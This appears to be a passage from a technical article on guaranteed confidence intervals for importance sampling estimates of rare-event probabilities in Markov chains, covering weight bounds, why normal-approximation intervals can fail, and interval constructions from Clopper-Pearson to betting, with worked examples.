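# Guaranteed confidence intervals for importance sampling: likelihood-ratio bounds and coupling

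## What does importance sampling estimate, and when is its confidence interval guaranteed?

Importance sampling uses computer simulation to estimate the probability of an event so rare that ordinary simulation would almost never show it. The simulator runs an altered version of the system in which the event is common, then multiplies each run's result by a factor that corrects for the alteration. *Beyond Decisiveness of Infinite Markov Chains* (Barbot, Bouyer and Haddad, 2024) dates the technique to the 1950s. *Accélération pour le Model Checking Statistique* (Barbot, 2014) lists typical uses, including estimating the probability of two redundant components failing at once, a telecommunication system overflowing, or a particle passing through a thick layer of material.

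An estimate alone often does not answer the question that prompted it. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) give the example of an aircraft terrain warning that sometimes sounds too late. A certification authority must compare the failure rate with a numerical limit, and an estimate of 0.003 does not show how confident anyone can be that the rate exceeds 0.001. The authority needs an interval and a trustworthy figure for how often such intervals contain the true rate. Ray and Thakkar note that rare-event methods typically give only a point estimate or an interval justified in the limit of infinitely many samples. A few constructions give an interval that is valid at every sample size, including one by Barbot, Haddad and Picaronny (2012) in *Coupling and Importance Sampling for Statistical Model Checking*.

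### Markov chains and the target probability

A discrete-time Markov chain consists of a set of states, an initial state s₀ and a table of transition probabilities P(s,t), where P(s,t) is the chance that a chain in state s moves next to state t. This chance does not depend on how the chain reached s. The target state s₊ represents the event of interest, usually a failure, and the rejecting state s₋ represents a run that has ended without it. Both are absorbing, so the chain never leaves them. Barbot and colleagues assume that every run reaches one or the other with probability 1. The target probability p is the probability that a run from s₀ reaches s₊. A modeller can put many questions in this form by merging all failure states into s₊ and all safe endings into s₋. The chain as the modeller wrote it is called the nominal model.

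A small example will serve throughout. A machine has three interchangeable units and one repairer, and the state is the number of broken units. At each step another unit breaks with probability 1/4, or the repairer mends one with probability 3/4. The run starts with one broken unit. It reaches the target when all three are broken and the rejecting state when none is. Write μ(s) for the probability of reaching the target from state s, so that μ(0) = 0 and μ(3) = 1. The two states in between satisfy

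μ(1) = ¼·μ(2) + ¾·0

μ(2) = ¼·1 + ¾·μ(1)

and the solution is μ(1) = 1/13, μ(2) = 4/13. The target probability is therefore 1/13.

A chain this small can be solved without simulation, using one equation per state. But the number of states can multiply with every component added to a system, until the equations no longer fit in a computer's memory. A simulator only has to store the current state. Statistical model checking, the 2012 paper's field, simulates many random runs and counts those that have the property in question.

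In plain simulation the analyst draws N independent runs from the nominal model, counts the K runs that hit the target, and reports K/N. The mean of this estimate is p and its variance is p(1−p)/N. The trouble comes when p is tiny, because the number of runs needed to see even one hit grows as 1/p, as *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) points out. Barbot and colleagues put figures on it. Let p be 10⁻¹³ and let the analyst simulate 10¹⁰ runs, which is already a large number. The expected number of hits is one thousandth, and the chance of no hit at all is

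(1 − 10⁻¹³)^(10¹⁰) ≈ e^(−0.001) > 0.999.

So the estimate is almost always 0. Otherwise it is at least 10⁻¹⁰, which is a thousand times p. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of p would take about 100/p = 10¹⁵ runs. Even simple systems can have probabilities this small. If the machine above had 28 units instead of three, with the same two step probabilities, p would be 2/(3²⁸ − 1), or about 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁴.

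### Proposals and weights

Importance sampling replaces the table P by another table P′, the proposal, and draws the runs from that. The weight of a run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that ends in the target is its likelihood ratio, the probability of the run under the nominal model divided by its probability under the proposal:

W = [P(s₀,s₁)/P′(s₀,s₁)] × … × [P(sₙ₋₁,sₙ)/P′(sₙ₋₁,sₙ)].

The simulator can compute the weight during the run by starting from 1, multiplying by P/P′ at each step, and setting the result to 0 if the run ends in the rejecting state. The estimate of p is the average of the N weights. If P′ equals P, every weight is 1 or 0 and the method reduces to plain simulation.

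The average is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is exactly p, and the proof is short. Write P(ω) and P′(ω) for the probabilities of a whole run ω under the two tables. Only runs that reach the target have a nonzero weight, so the mean weight under the proposal is

E(W) = Σ P′(ω) · P(ω)/P′(ω) = Σ P(ω) = p,

where the sums go over all runs that reach the target. The factor P′(ω) cancels. Barbot reaches the same result by another route: he writes one linear equation per state for the expected weight, and after the correction factor cancels, the system is the one that defines μ.

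In the machine example, suppose the proposal gives breakage and repair a probability of 1/2 each. The quickest run to failure, 1→2→3, then has weight (¼ ÷ ½)² = 1/4. Every detour through a repair and a fresh breakage multiplies the weight by 3/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. Runs with k detours have probability (1/4)^(k+1) under this proposal, and the mean weight is

Σ (1/4)^(k+1) · (1/4)(3/4)^k = (1/16) ÷ (1 − 3/16) = 1/13,

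as it should be. One run in three now hits the target, where plain simulation had one in thirteen.

The cancellation requires the proposal to give positive probability to every run that reaches the target under the nominal model. If the proposal excludes some of these runs, the sum omits them and the estimate converges to a number below p. This error may not be visible in the output. Suppose the proposal for the machine makes breakage certain in states 1 and 2. Every simulated run is then 1→2→3 with a weight of exactly 1/16, so the estimate shows no variation between runs even though it is below p.

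Barbot and colleagues impose the condition on each transition, which makes it easy to check. Wherever P(s,t) is positive, P′(s,t) must be positive too, unless t is the rejecting state. The proposal may also contain transitions that the nominal model lacks. A run that uses one has probability 0 under the nominal model, and hence weight 0, so it only wastes simulation effort. Runs under the proposal must also reach s₊ or s₋ with probability 1, so that the simulation ends.

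Every proposal that meets the condition gives an unbiased estimate, but the variance of the weights differs between proposals and can guide the choice. Barbot shows this on a standard test case of two queues in series, where the event is that the system reaches five clients before it empties, which has probability 0.0089. As he raises the arrival probability in the proposal above its nominal value of 0.1, the variance falls to a minimum and then rises.

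### The proposal with zero variance

There is a best proposal, and its formula is simple. For every state s from which the target is reachable, set

P′(s,t) = P(s,t) · μ(t)/μ(s).

These are proper probabilities, because μ(s) is the average of μ(t) over the possible next states, so each row sums to 1. The proposal never enters the rejecting state, where μ is 0. It is in fact the nominal chain conditioned on reaching the target. Along a run that ends in s₊, each step contributes the factor P/P′ = μ(s)/μ(t) to the weight, and the product telescopes:

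W = [μ(s₀)/μ(s₁)] × [μ(s₁)/μ(s₂)] × … × [μ(sₙ₋₁)/μ(s₊)] = μ(s₀)/μ(s₊) = p,

since μ(s₊) = 1. Every run hits the target and every weight equals p. One run would be enough.

For the machine, the formula makes breakage certain in state 1 (¼ × 4/13 ÷ 1/13 = 1). In state 2, it gives breakage a probability of 13/16 and repair 3/16. The direct run has weight ¼ × (¼ ÷ 13/16) = 1/13. A run with one detour has the extra factor (¾ ÷ 3/16) × ¼ = 1, so its weight is also 1/13. The faulty proposal above also produced identical weights, but this one keeps a small chance of repair in state 2.

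However, the formula contains μ for every state, including μ(s₀), which is p itself. Barbot and colleagues remark that the result therefore appears to have no practical application. The same difficulty arises outside Markov chains. *Importance sampling of unbounded random stopping times* (2026) explains that, for the mean of any non-negative random quantity, the variance-minimising law depends on that mean, so nobody can sample from it directly. The construction also works for quantities other than the probability of hitting a target. In *Exponential convergence of adaptive importance sampling estimators for Markov chain expectations* (2018), the quantity is the total reward that a run collects, and the weighted total again equals its expected value with probability 1.

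An analyst can still use the formula by replacing μ with an approximation, in the hope that the weights will be nearly constant. Several methods do this, including that of Barbot, Haddad and Picaronny, which takes the approximation from a smaller chain.

### Coverage and the Clopper-Pearson interval

Suppose an analyst repeats an entire experiment many times, each time with N fresh runs, and computes an interval [l, u] from each batch. The coverage is the probability that the interval contains p, or in other words the long-run fraction of repetitions in which it does. The interval is guaranteed at confidence level 1 − δ if

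Pr(l ≤ p ≤ u) ≥ 1 − δ

at every sample size N and for every system that meets the stated assumptions, whatever its p. The last words matter. Several popular intervals for proportions reach the stated level only on average over all values of p, as Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, point out, and so fall short for some values. The analyst, who does not know p, cannot tell whether the case at hand is one of them.

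The interval most people learn first is the normal-approximation interval, the sample mean plus or minus z·σ̂/√N, where σ̂ is the sample standard deviation and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. By the central limit theorem, its coverage approaches 95% as N grows, provided the variance is finite. But the theorem doesn't give the coverage for any particular N, and in the example with 10¹⁰ runs, the interval shrinks to the single point 0 whenever no run hits the target.

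For plain simulation a guaranteed interval has existed since 1934, when Clopper and Pearson published theirs. It rests on the fact that each run has only two outcomes, hit or no hit, so that the number of hits K follows a binomial distribution with parameters N and p. The interval collects every candidate value θ under which the observed count would not be too surprising in either direction: a count of K or fewer must have probability above δ/2, and so must a count of K or more. The guarantee follows at once. The true p drops out only if K is so low, or so high, that its tail probability under p is at most δ/2. Each of these accidents has probability at most δ/2, and together they have probability at most δ. In closed form the interval is

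[ B(δ/2; K, N − K + 1), B(1 − δ/2; K + 1, N − K) ],

where B(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters a and b. The lower end is 0 when K = 0 and the upper end is 1 when K = N.

A guaranteed confidence interval can still be far too wide to use. With 10¹⁰ runs, no hits and a level of 95%, the interval extends from 0 to 1 − 0.025^(1/N), or about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. It contains the true value, 10⁻¹³, but its upper end is 3,700 times that value. If one run hits, the interval extends from roughly 2.5 × 10⁻¹² to 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and misses the true value. This happens in about one experiment in a thousand, well within the 5% that the level allows.

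The guarantee also assumes that the analyst fixes N in advance. Budde and colleagues show that it no longer holds if the analyst recomputes the interval after every run and stops once it is narrow enough, because the interval's width is correlated with the sample mean. Their survey of statistical model checkers suggests that few developers have accounted for this. Five of the eight tools that let the user fix the number of runs used a method with a proven guarantee by default, compared with two of the ten that stop at a requested precision. Some intervals remain valid under such stopping, and Ray and Thakkar build their estimator on one.

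The Clopper-Pearson interval relies on each run having only two possible outcomes, but importance sampling weights can take many values, and their distribution is generally unknown. If every run that hits the target has the same known weight c, however, the number of hits is again binomial, now with success probability p/c, and multiplying the Clopper-Pearson interval by c gives a guaranteed interval for p. Swapping the machine's two probabilities, so that breakage has probability 3/4 and repair 1/4, gives a proposal with this property. Every run to failure contains exactly two more breakages than repairs, so its weight is (1/3)² = 1/9 whatever its length. When the weights of hits vary, the analyst needs some other proved fact about the weights, normally an upper bound. Without such a fact, Barbot and colleagues (2024) call the usual interval only "indicative".

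A guaranteed 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain p in at least 95% of repeated experiments. Any particular interval either contains p or does not, so the 95% is not the probability that it does. The guarantee also assumes that the runs are independent, although a deterministic program generates the pseudo-random numbers behind them. Barbot accepts this assumption on the grounds that distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones would take an enormous sample.

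In practice, it matters more that p is a property of the model as written. Suppose the repairer of the 28-unit machine actually succeeds with probability 0.70 at each step, but the modeller wrote 0.75. The target probability is 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the nominal model and 6.6 × 10⁻¹¹ for the real machine, about 760 times as high. A guaranteed interval would cover the nominal model's probability at the promised rate, and more runs would only narrow the interval around that value.

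## Why can the usual interval be wrong?

The normal-approximation interval takes both its centre and its width from the observed weights. If the simulation has not yet produced the runs that matter most, both will be wrong. This happens easily with the three-unit machine. One proposal above made breakage certain, which excluded every run with a repair and gave the estimate 1/16. If the analyst instead gives breakage a probability of 0.99 and repair 0.01 in both states, the proposal meets the condition for an unbiased estimate.

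A direct run to failure has weight (0.25/0.99)² ≈ 0.064. Each detour through a repair and a new breakage multiplies the weight by (0.75/0.01) × (0.25/0.99) ≈ 19, but only about one run in a hundred makes a detour. The chance that none of 100 runs makes one is 0.9901¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. When none does, every hit has weight 0.064 and the upper end of the interval stays below 0.065, while the true value is 1/13 ≈ 0.077. So a nominal 95% interval misses the true value in at least 37% of experiments, even though nearly every run reaches the target. A single detour raises the estimate from about 0.063 to 0.075 and widens the interval enough to cover the true value.

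Barbot explains that some transitions are less likely under the proposal than under the nominal model, and runs that use them are rare but carry large weights. Until one of these runs is sampled, the average weight and the estimated variance are both too low, because the missing weights would have raised them. The interval is then narrow and lies below p. According to Barbot, this happens often enough that people usually read importance sampling results as underestimates. In his test case with two queues, the chance of a large weight rises steeply as the proposal raises the arrival probability.

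### A proposal with infinite variance

In the worst case, the weights have infinite variance. Barbot gives an example with three states. In the initial state, the chain either stays or moves to the target, each with probability 1/2. It can never reach the rejecting state, so p = 1. The proposal stays with probability 1/4 and moves to the target with probability 3/4. This change looks harmless because it only shortens the runs.

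Each repetition of the loop multiplies the weight by ½ ÷ ¼ = 2, and the final step multiplies it by ½ ÷ ¾ = 2/3. A run of n steps therefore has weight 2ⁿ/3, and its probability under the proposal is 3/4ⁿ. The mean is right:

E(W) = Σ (2ⁿ/3) · (3/4ⁿ) = Σ 1/2ⁿ = 1.

But the second moment is

E(W²) = Σ (4ⁿ/9) · (3/4ⁿ) = Σ 1/3 = ∞,

since every run length contributes the same amount.

With ten runs, the coverage of the 95% interval can be worked out by hand. If all ten runs take one step, every weight is 2/3 and the interval is the single point 2/3. If one or two runs take two steps and the rest take one, the interval still ends below 1. These outcomes have a combined probability of 0.36, so the coverage is about 64%, and in nearly all the misses the interval is too low.

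Even when the variance is infinite, the estimate converges, because the law of large numbers needs only a finite mean, and the average weight tends to 1. Barbot's conclusion that nothing guarantees convergence in this case is therefore too strong for the estimate itself. But the usual central limit theorem needs a finite variance, so the interval loses its standard justification. The output doesn't show this problem, because the variance estimated from a finite sample is always finite.

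Proposals based on established theory can have the same defect. A well-known proposal for queues in series swaps the arrival probability with the slowest server's service probability. It comes from large deviations theory, the study of how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink. Barbot cites a proof that the resulting estimator can have infinite variance for some parameter values.

### Why the weights alone give no upper limit

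Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, showed that no better formula can make the interval valid whatever the weights. As Romano and Wolf (2000) summarise the theorem in *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency*, no bounded confidence interval for a mean can keep its stated level for every distribution and every sample size unless something restricts the distribution.

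For weights the argument is short. Let F be their distribution, with mean p, and let q be any number above p and no larger than 1. Now alter F slightly. With probability 1 − ε the weight comes from F as before, and with probability ε it takes the single value

v = (q − (1 − ε)p)/ε,

which is huge when ε is tiny. The altered distribution has mean q. But N draws from it avoid the value v with probability (1 − ε)^N, and when they do, they look exactly like N draws from F.

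Suppose a procedure computes an upper limit U that is valid at level 1 − δ for every weight distribution. Under the altered distribution, U falls below q with probability at most δ. Since the data look like draws from F with probability (1 − ε)^N, the chance that U falls below q under F itself is at most δ/(1 − ε)^N. We can make ε as small as we like, so this chance is at most δ. With q = 1, this means that however small p is, the procedure returns an upper limit of 1 or more with probability at least 1 − δ. Such a limit is uninformative, because p is a probability and so cannot exceed 1.

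Suppose p is 10⁻⁶, ε is 10⁻⁹ and v is 10⁷. The altered distribution then has a mean of about 0.01, ten thousand times the original, yet with probability 0.999 the change will not appear in a million runs. In this example, the nominal model has a route to failure with probability 0.01, but the proposal follows that route on average once in a billion runs. An analyst who overlooked the route when designing the proposal would be in this position.

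Stopping rules do not help, because the setting described in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) already allows randomised sampling in which the analyst decides along the way whether to continue. The fact that the values come from a Markov chain does not help either, because a finite chain can reproduce any such distribution with a rare, huge value, as Budde and colleagues observe.

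The argument assumes that the analyst knows nothing about the weights beyond their observed values. An analyst who has the two transition tables knows more, and may be able to prove that no weight exceeds some bound M. A value no larger than M needs a probability of at least d/M to raise the mean by d, so a sample of many more than M/d runs is unlikely to miss it.

### Lower limits

A hidden large weight can only mean that p is higher than it appears. Lower limits are therefore safe from it, and a valid one follows from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative random quantity reaches 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. The average weight p̂ is non-negative and has mean p, so

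Pr(p̂ ≥ p/δ) ≤ δ, and hence p > δ·p̂ with probability at least 1 − δ.

At the 95% confidence level, the lower limit is one twentieth of the estimate. It holds at every sample size, even when the variance is infinite, but it does not tighten as N grows.

Budde and colleagues construct a lower limit on the mean and prove that it is valid at every N for any non-negative quantity with a finite mean. They also prove that it converges to that mean. Their method takes N observed values, sets the largest ones to zero, and averages the result. The fraction set to zero is √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)), which at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) is the top 4.3% of 1,000 runs or the top 0.14% of a million. The method relies on the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution function can differ from the true one, whatever the true one is. Across 44 benchmark cases, the distance between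 the lower limit and the true value shrank by a factor of 2.6 on average for every tenfold increase in runs.

The method was designed for expected rewards, with rare events left to future work, but importance sampling weights meet both conditions. On Barbot's example, it gives a lower limit of roughly 0.80 with 1,000 runs and 0.96 with a million, while Markov's inequality gives about 0.05. But if only a very small fraction of the runs hit the target, the method may set every positive weight to zero.

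A lower limit on the failure rate can show that a system fails too often, but certifying that it fails rarely enough takes an upper limit, which requires the analyst to know something about the weights.

### How many runs are enough?

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, approach the problem from the proposal's side. Let P* be the nominal model conditioned on reaching the target, which is also the proposal with zero variance. Their measure of a proposal's quality is

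D = the mean of ln(W/p) over runs drawn from P*,

the Kullback-Leibler divergence between P* and the proposal. It is 0 if every run that reaches the target has weight p, and it grows as typical failures become less likely under the proposal. Their theorem for rare events puts the necessary and sufficient number of runs at about e^D, provided that ln(W/p) usually stays close to its mean D.

The precise statement has two halves. With N = e^(D+t) runs,

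E|p̂/p − 1| ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2·√Pr(ln(W/p) > D + t/2),

and with N = e^(D−t) runs, for any c between 0 and 1,

Pr(p̂ ≥ (1 − c)p) ≤ e^(−t/2) + Pr(ln(W/p) ≤ D − t/2)/(1 − c).

The probabilities on the right refer to runs drawn from P*. The estimate is close to p when the number of runs is well above the threshold, and almost certainly too low when it is well below. For plain simulation, W/p is always 1/p on a hit, so the threshold is 1/p, which matches the earlier count. For the machine with breakage and repair at 1/2 each, e^D is about 3, compared with 13 for plain simulation.

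Calculating the required sample size from the variance gives a different figure, often a much larger one. Chatterjee and Diaconis take the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin and reweight it to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. By their formulas, e^D is about 3,700, although fluctuations in the logarithm of the weight can raise or lower the required sample size by a factor of about 50. The calculation from the true variance gives 2.8 million samples.

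The analyst usually does not know the true variance and estimates it from the same weights, which makes the problem worse. In the coin example, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small for every sample size up to a million, but comparison with the actual error showed that this was a false sign of convergence. Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove a general result about an analyst who stops as soon as the estimated variance falls below a tolerance ε. With probability at least 1 − 4ε, the analyst stops by a sample size that depends only on ε, however bad the proposal. For ε = 0.1, their bound on that sample size is about 2 × 10³⁰³, which is too large for the theorem to be of direct practical use, and they present it as a conceptual objection. They have no proof for the self-normalised estimates that practitioners use more often.

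They suggest replacing it with the expected share of the largest weight in the total. A value below, say, 0.01 would indicate that no single run dominates. They also give a counterexample, in which the proposal picks uniformly among a million points. All the points have weight 1/2 except one, whose weight is about 500,000. A thousand draws will probably miss that point. The largest share is then 1/1,000, so the sample passes the test, but the estimate is 1/2 and the true value is 1. This is the altered distribution from the previous argument, and any diagnostic based only on the sampled weights will fail on it.

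Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) show in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that, as the problem and the sample size change together, the estimate converges to p exactly when the ratio W/(pN) tends to 0 for runs drawn from P*. Roughly, the weight of a typical failure of the nominal model must be small compared with the total of all N weights. They also show that a growing number of hits does not guarantee this.

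These results concern the accuracy of the estimate, and an accurate estimate can come with a bad interval. In Barbot's example, D is only ln(4/3), so a few runs give a fair estimate despite the infinite variance. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) likewise notes that when the second moment is infinite, the mean squared error is infinite but the mean absolute error may be moderate. For the machine with breakage at 0.99, D is about 0.49, less than half its value for the proposal with equal probabilities. Most experiments put the estimate within 20% of p, but the interval still misses p more than a third of the time.

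### How often do intervals fail in existing tools?

In the survey by Budde and colleagues, five tools had a proven default method for estimating probabilities from a fixed number of runs. All five used methods for runs with two possible outcomes, so their guarantees don't cover runs with varying weights. Estimating expected rewards is closer to importance sampling, because a run can return many different values. Only two tools used a proven method for expected rewards, and only when an upper bound was obvious. Without an obvious bound, Plasma Lab reported an estimate with no interval, and Cosmos, in which Barbot implemented his importance sampling method, used the normal approximation.

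Budde and colleagues also measured coverage on 44 cases from a public benchmark collection. For each case, they computed a 95% interval for an expected reward from 1,000 runs and repeated this 5,000 times. The normal-approximation interval had an average coverage of 94.6% and a minimum of 90.8%, and the shortfall was statistically significant in ten cases. Coverage was worse under the Chow-Robbins rule, which adds runs until the interval is as narrow as requested. The minimum was then 72.3%, and the shortfall was significant in 16 cases. Intervals based on known bounds never fell short of 95%.

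For a fixed number of runs, the approximation was only slightly off on most of these models, but they are ordinary models without importance sampling. On a small chain where an outcome of probability 1/1,000 carries a very large reward, the coverage with 500 runs was about 39%, almost exactly the chance of seeing that outcome at least once (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰).

### The defence of the normal approximation

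Reijsbergen, de Boer and Scheinhardt (2016), in *Hypothesis testing for rare-event simulation*, defend the usual practice but concede that one generally cannot know when N is large enough. They agree that good rigorous alternatives exist when each run is a hit or a miss, but in much of simulation the central limit theorem is the only method available. Their example is the mean waiting time in a queue, where waiting times have no upper bound known in advance. At any finite N, a very rare and very long wait could still occur and change both the mean and the variance. Analysts trust that this will not happen because they understand the model, and practitioners generally accept the result.

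They ask for the same trust in importance sampling. With a good proposal, the weights have no long tail and the approximation can give a good interval. A bad proposal occasionally produces very large weights, so the approximation needs a very large N. People therefore usually concentrate on choosing a good proposal, preferably one with a proved property such as asymptotic efficiency, and then apply the central limit theorem. They argue that a hypothesis test built on such an interval is no more dangerous than the interval itself.

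The benchmark averages above give this some support, since the approximation did tolerably well wherever extreme values were absent. But the test that Reijsbergen and colleagues settle on, the Chow-Robbins rule, had the lowest coverage in the measurements by Budde and colleagues. Reijsbergen and colleagues find that the other tests based on the central limit theorem don't carry over to importance sampling, because those tests need the variance as a function of p.

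The larger difficulty is the premise that the weights have no long tail, which somebody has to prove for the proposal in use. Asymptotic efficiency does not prove it. The property concerns a family of models whose target probability shrinks to 0, and requires that ln E(W²)/ln E(W) tend to 2. This describes how the second moment scales along the family and leaves open the coverage for one model at one N. Bounded relative error, a stronger property, requires E(W²)/p² to stay below some constant C. If the analyst knew C, Chebyshev's inequality would give a guaranteed interval at once, because

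Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ a·p) ≤ (C − 1)/(N·a²).

The property by itself asserts only that such a constant exists.

A proposal can also do very well by one standard and still give weights with infinite variance. Beh and colleagues show this in a test case they call usually favourable, the event that a standard normal variable, taken along one direction in a space of any dimension, exceeds a level α. Their proposal is the normal distribution with the smallest D, which is what the widely used cross-entropy method aims for. As α grows and p shrinks to 0, D approaches ½ ln(2π/e) ≈ 0.42, so the number of runs needed for a good estimate no longer has to grow like 1/p. But this proposal is narrower than the nominal distribution, so the weights grow without limit far beyond α. Their variance is infinite whenever λ, the proposal's variance in the critical direction, is below 1/2. λ is 0.36 at α = 0, where the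 event has probability 1/2, and it falls further as the event becomes rarer, so the weights have infinite variance for every rare event of this kind.

The comparison with the queue is also imperfect because a very long wait that the simulation misses is rare in the queue itself, while the runs that importance sampling misses may be a common way for the system to fail and rare only under the analyst's proposal. An analyst who misunderstands how the system fails will build that mistake into the proposal, then rely on the same mistaken understanding to justify assumptions about the tail of the weights.

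## How does a bound on the weights give a valid interval, and how small must it be?

Suppose the analyst has proved that every weight lies between 0 and a number M, the weight bound. For some Markov models the analyst can prove this directly, and the coupling method derives a bound from a smaller model. In the three-unit machine with breakage and repair at 1/2 each, every detour lowers the weight, so M is 1/4, the weight of the direct run to failure. Any such bound makes a valid upper limit possible, but if M is much larger than p, the limit may be too high to use.

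### Hoeffding's interval

The simplest construction dates from 1963 and uses only M, the number of runs N and the average weight p̂. Hoeffding's interval is

p̂ ± M·√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)),

and it contains p with probability at least 1 − δ at every N.

The proof starts from a fact about any random quantity X between 0 and 1 with mean μ: for every number λ, the mean of exp(λ(X − μ)) is at most exp(λ²/8). Take X = W/M. Because the runs are independent, the mean of the exponential of the sum over N runs is at most exp(Nλ²/8). By Markov's inequality, the average of the X values then exceeds μ by a or more with probability at most

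exp(−λNa + Nλ²/8).

This is smallest at λ = 4a, where it equals exp(−2Na²). Setting that equal to δ/2, solving for a, and multiplying by M to return to the original scale gives the half-width above. The same argument covers errors in the other direction. For the machine, 1,000 runs give a half-width of about 0.011, and the true value is 0.077.

The interval's width depends heavily on M, as a rarer event shows. Suppose p is 2 × 10⁻⁹ and the analyst simulates 10,000 runs for a 95% confidence interval. With M = 10⁻⁸, the half-width is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 7% of p. With M = 10⁻⁶, it is 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, about seven times p, and the interval extends from 0 to 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. Reijsbergen and colleagues use this formula for a database system in which they can prove that M is about 0.0115. They remark that a bound of 1 would lead to very conservative tests. In their system, it would make the interval 87 times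 as wide.

The half-width does not depend on the observed weights. It allows for the worst case, in which half of the weights are 0 and half are M, so that their variance is M²/4. But weights with a small mean cannot vary that much. Since W is at most M, W² is at most M·W, and therefore

E(W²) ≤ M·p and Var(W) ≤ p(M − p).

Hoeffding's interval does not use this limit on the variance, which is about 125 times smaller than M²/4 in the example with M = 10⁻⁶.

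### Weights that are either 0 or M

The variance reaches p(M − p) when every run that hits the target has weight M. In that case, multiplying the Clopper-Pearson limits by M gives valid limits for p, as it did for the machine whose two probabilities were swapped. With M = 10⁻⁸, about 2,000 of the 10,000 runs hit the target and the interval's half-width is about 7.9 × 10⁻¹¹, a little over half of Hoeffding's. With M = 10⁻⁶, about 20 runs hit the target, and if exactly 20 do, the interval extends from 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ to 3.1 × 10⁻⁹. This interval is rough but usable, whereas Hoeffding's for the same runs is nearly useless.

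An analyst can bring any bounded weights into this form by random rounding. After each run, the analyst replaces the weight W by M with probability W/M and by 0 otherwise. The mean is still p, and the number of rounded weights equal to M is binomial with success probability p/M. Anyone who has proved a bound M can therefore use the scaled Clopper-Pearson interval. The rounding adds noise, which is wasteful if the original weights were nearly constant.

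The rounded version shows that estimating p from weights between 0 and M is at worst as hard as estimating the probability p/M by plain simulation. To get within 10% of p at the 95% level, the scaled interval needs about 384·(M/p − 1) runs, which is 1,500 runs for M = 10⁻⁸ and 190,000 for M = 10⁻⁶. Hoeffding's interval needs about 184·(M/p)² runs, which is 4,600 and 46 million for the same two values of M.

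### When only the second moment is known

Sometimes the analyst can prove a bound B on the second moment E(W²), although single weights may be arbitrarily large. The variance is then at most B, and Chebyshev's inequality gives the valid interval

p̂ ± √(B/(N·δ)).

In the running example, Chebyshev's inequality with B = 10⁻¹⁷ gives a half-width of 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, the same as Hoeffding's with M = 10⁻⁸. Chebyshev's interval widens faster as the confidence level rises, because its width grows with 1/√δ, while Hoeffding's grows with √ln(2/δ). Chebyshev's half-width is 4.5 times √(B/N) at the 95% level and 32 times √(B/N) at 99.9%, compared with 3.3 times for a normal approximation at 99.9%.

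A standard remedy is to split the runs into k groups and take the median of the group averages. If each group is large enough that, by Chebyshev's inequality, its average has at most a 1/4 chance of a large error, then the median has a large error with probability at most e^(−k/8). Ignoring the rounding of k to a whole number, the half-width becomes √(32·B·ln(1/δ)/N). Because the constant 32 is large, this interval is narrower than Chebyshev's only at confidence levels above about 99%.

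A weight bound also supplies a second-moment bound, because E(W²) is at most M·p. This bound contains the unknown p, but the analyst can keep every candidate value m that satisfies

(p̂ − m)² ≤ m(M − m)/(N·δ).

For M = 10⁻⁶ and p̂ = 2 × 10⁻⁹, the interval runs from 0.76 × 10⁻⁹ to 5.2 × 10⁻⁹. Even with this crude method, the upper limit is a third of Hoeffding's.

### Using the observed spread

The weights of a good proposal are often nearly constant, with a variance far below p(M − p). Bennett's inequality makes use of a small variance, but the analyst has to know it. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replaced the true variance with the sample variance V. Their inequality is one-sided. Applying it in both directions gives the interval

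p̂ ± ( √(2V·ln(4/δ)/N) + 7M·ln(4/δ)/(3(N − 1)) ).

Unlike the normal-approximation interval, this one allows for the chance that the sample variance underestimates the true variance. Maurer and Pontil prove that, for values between 0 and 1, the true standard deviation exceeds the sample standard deviation by more than √(2·ln(1/δ)/(N − 1)) with probability at most δ. They combine this with Bennett's inequality, and the allowance for an underestimated variance becomes part of the bound's second term.

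That second term contains M, and it remains even if all the observed weights are equal. Suppose the 10,000 weights have a standard deviation of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is a fifth of p. With M = 10⁻⁸, the two terms are about equal and the half-width is 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹, a sixth of Hoeffding's. With M = 10⁻⁶, the first term is still 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, but the second is 1.0 × 10⁻⁹, which is half of p.

Budde and colleagues recommend a different interval for bounded quantities, based on the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. For the upper limit, it replaces the smallest observations, a fixed share of the total, with M and averages the result. With 10,000 runs at the 95% level, that share is 1.4%. The interval is never wider than Hoeffding's and at best half as wide. When M is far above p, raising 1.4% of the weights to M raises the average by almost Hoeffding's half-width, so the method suits expected rewards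 better than rare events.

### Intervals from betting

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, test each candidate value m for the mean by playing a game against it. The player starts with a capital of 1. Before each run the player chooses a stake λ, which may depend on earlier runs, and after the run the capital is multiplied by

1 + λ(m − W).

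The player gains when the weight is below m and loses when it is above. The stake can be at most 1/(M − m), so that even a weight of M cannot make the capital negative. If m is the true mean, every bet is fair and the expected capital stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability is then at most δ/2 that the capital ever reaches 2/δ. If the capital reaches 2/δ, either the player has been very lucky or m is too high, so the analyst discards m. A second player bets in the other direction and eliminates values that are too low. The values that neither player eliminates form the confidence set.

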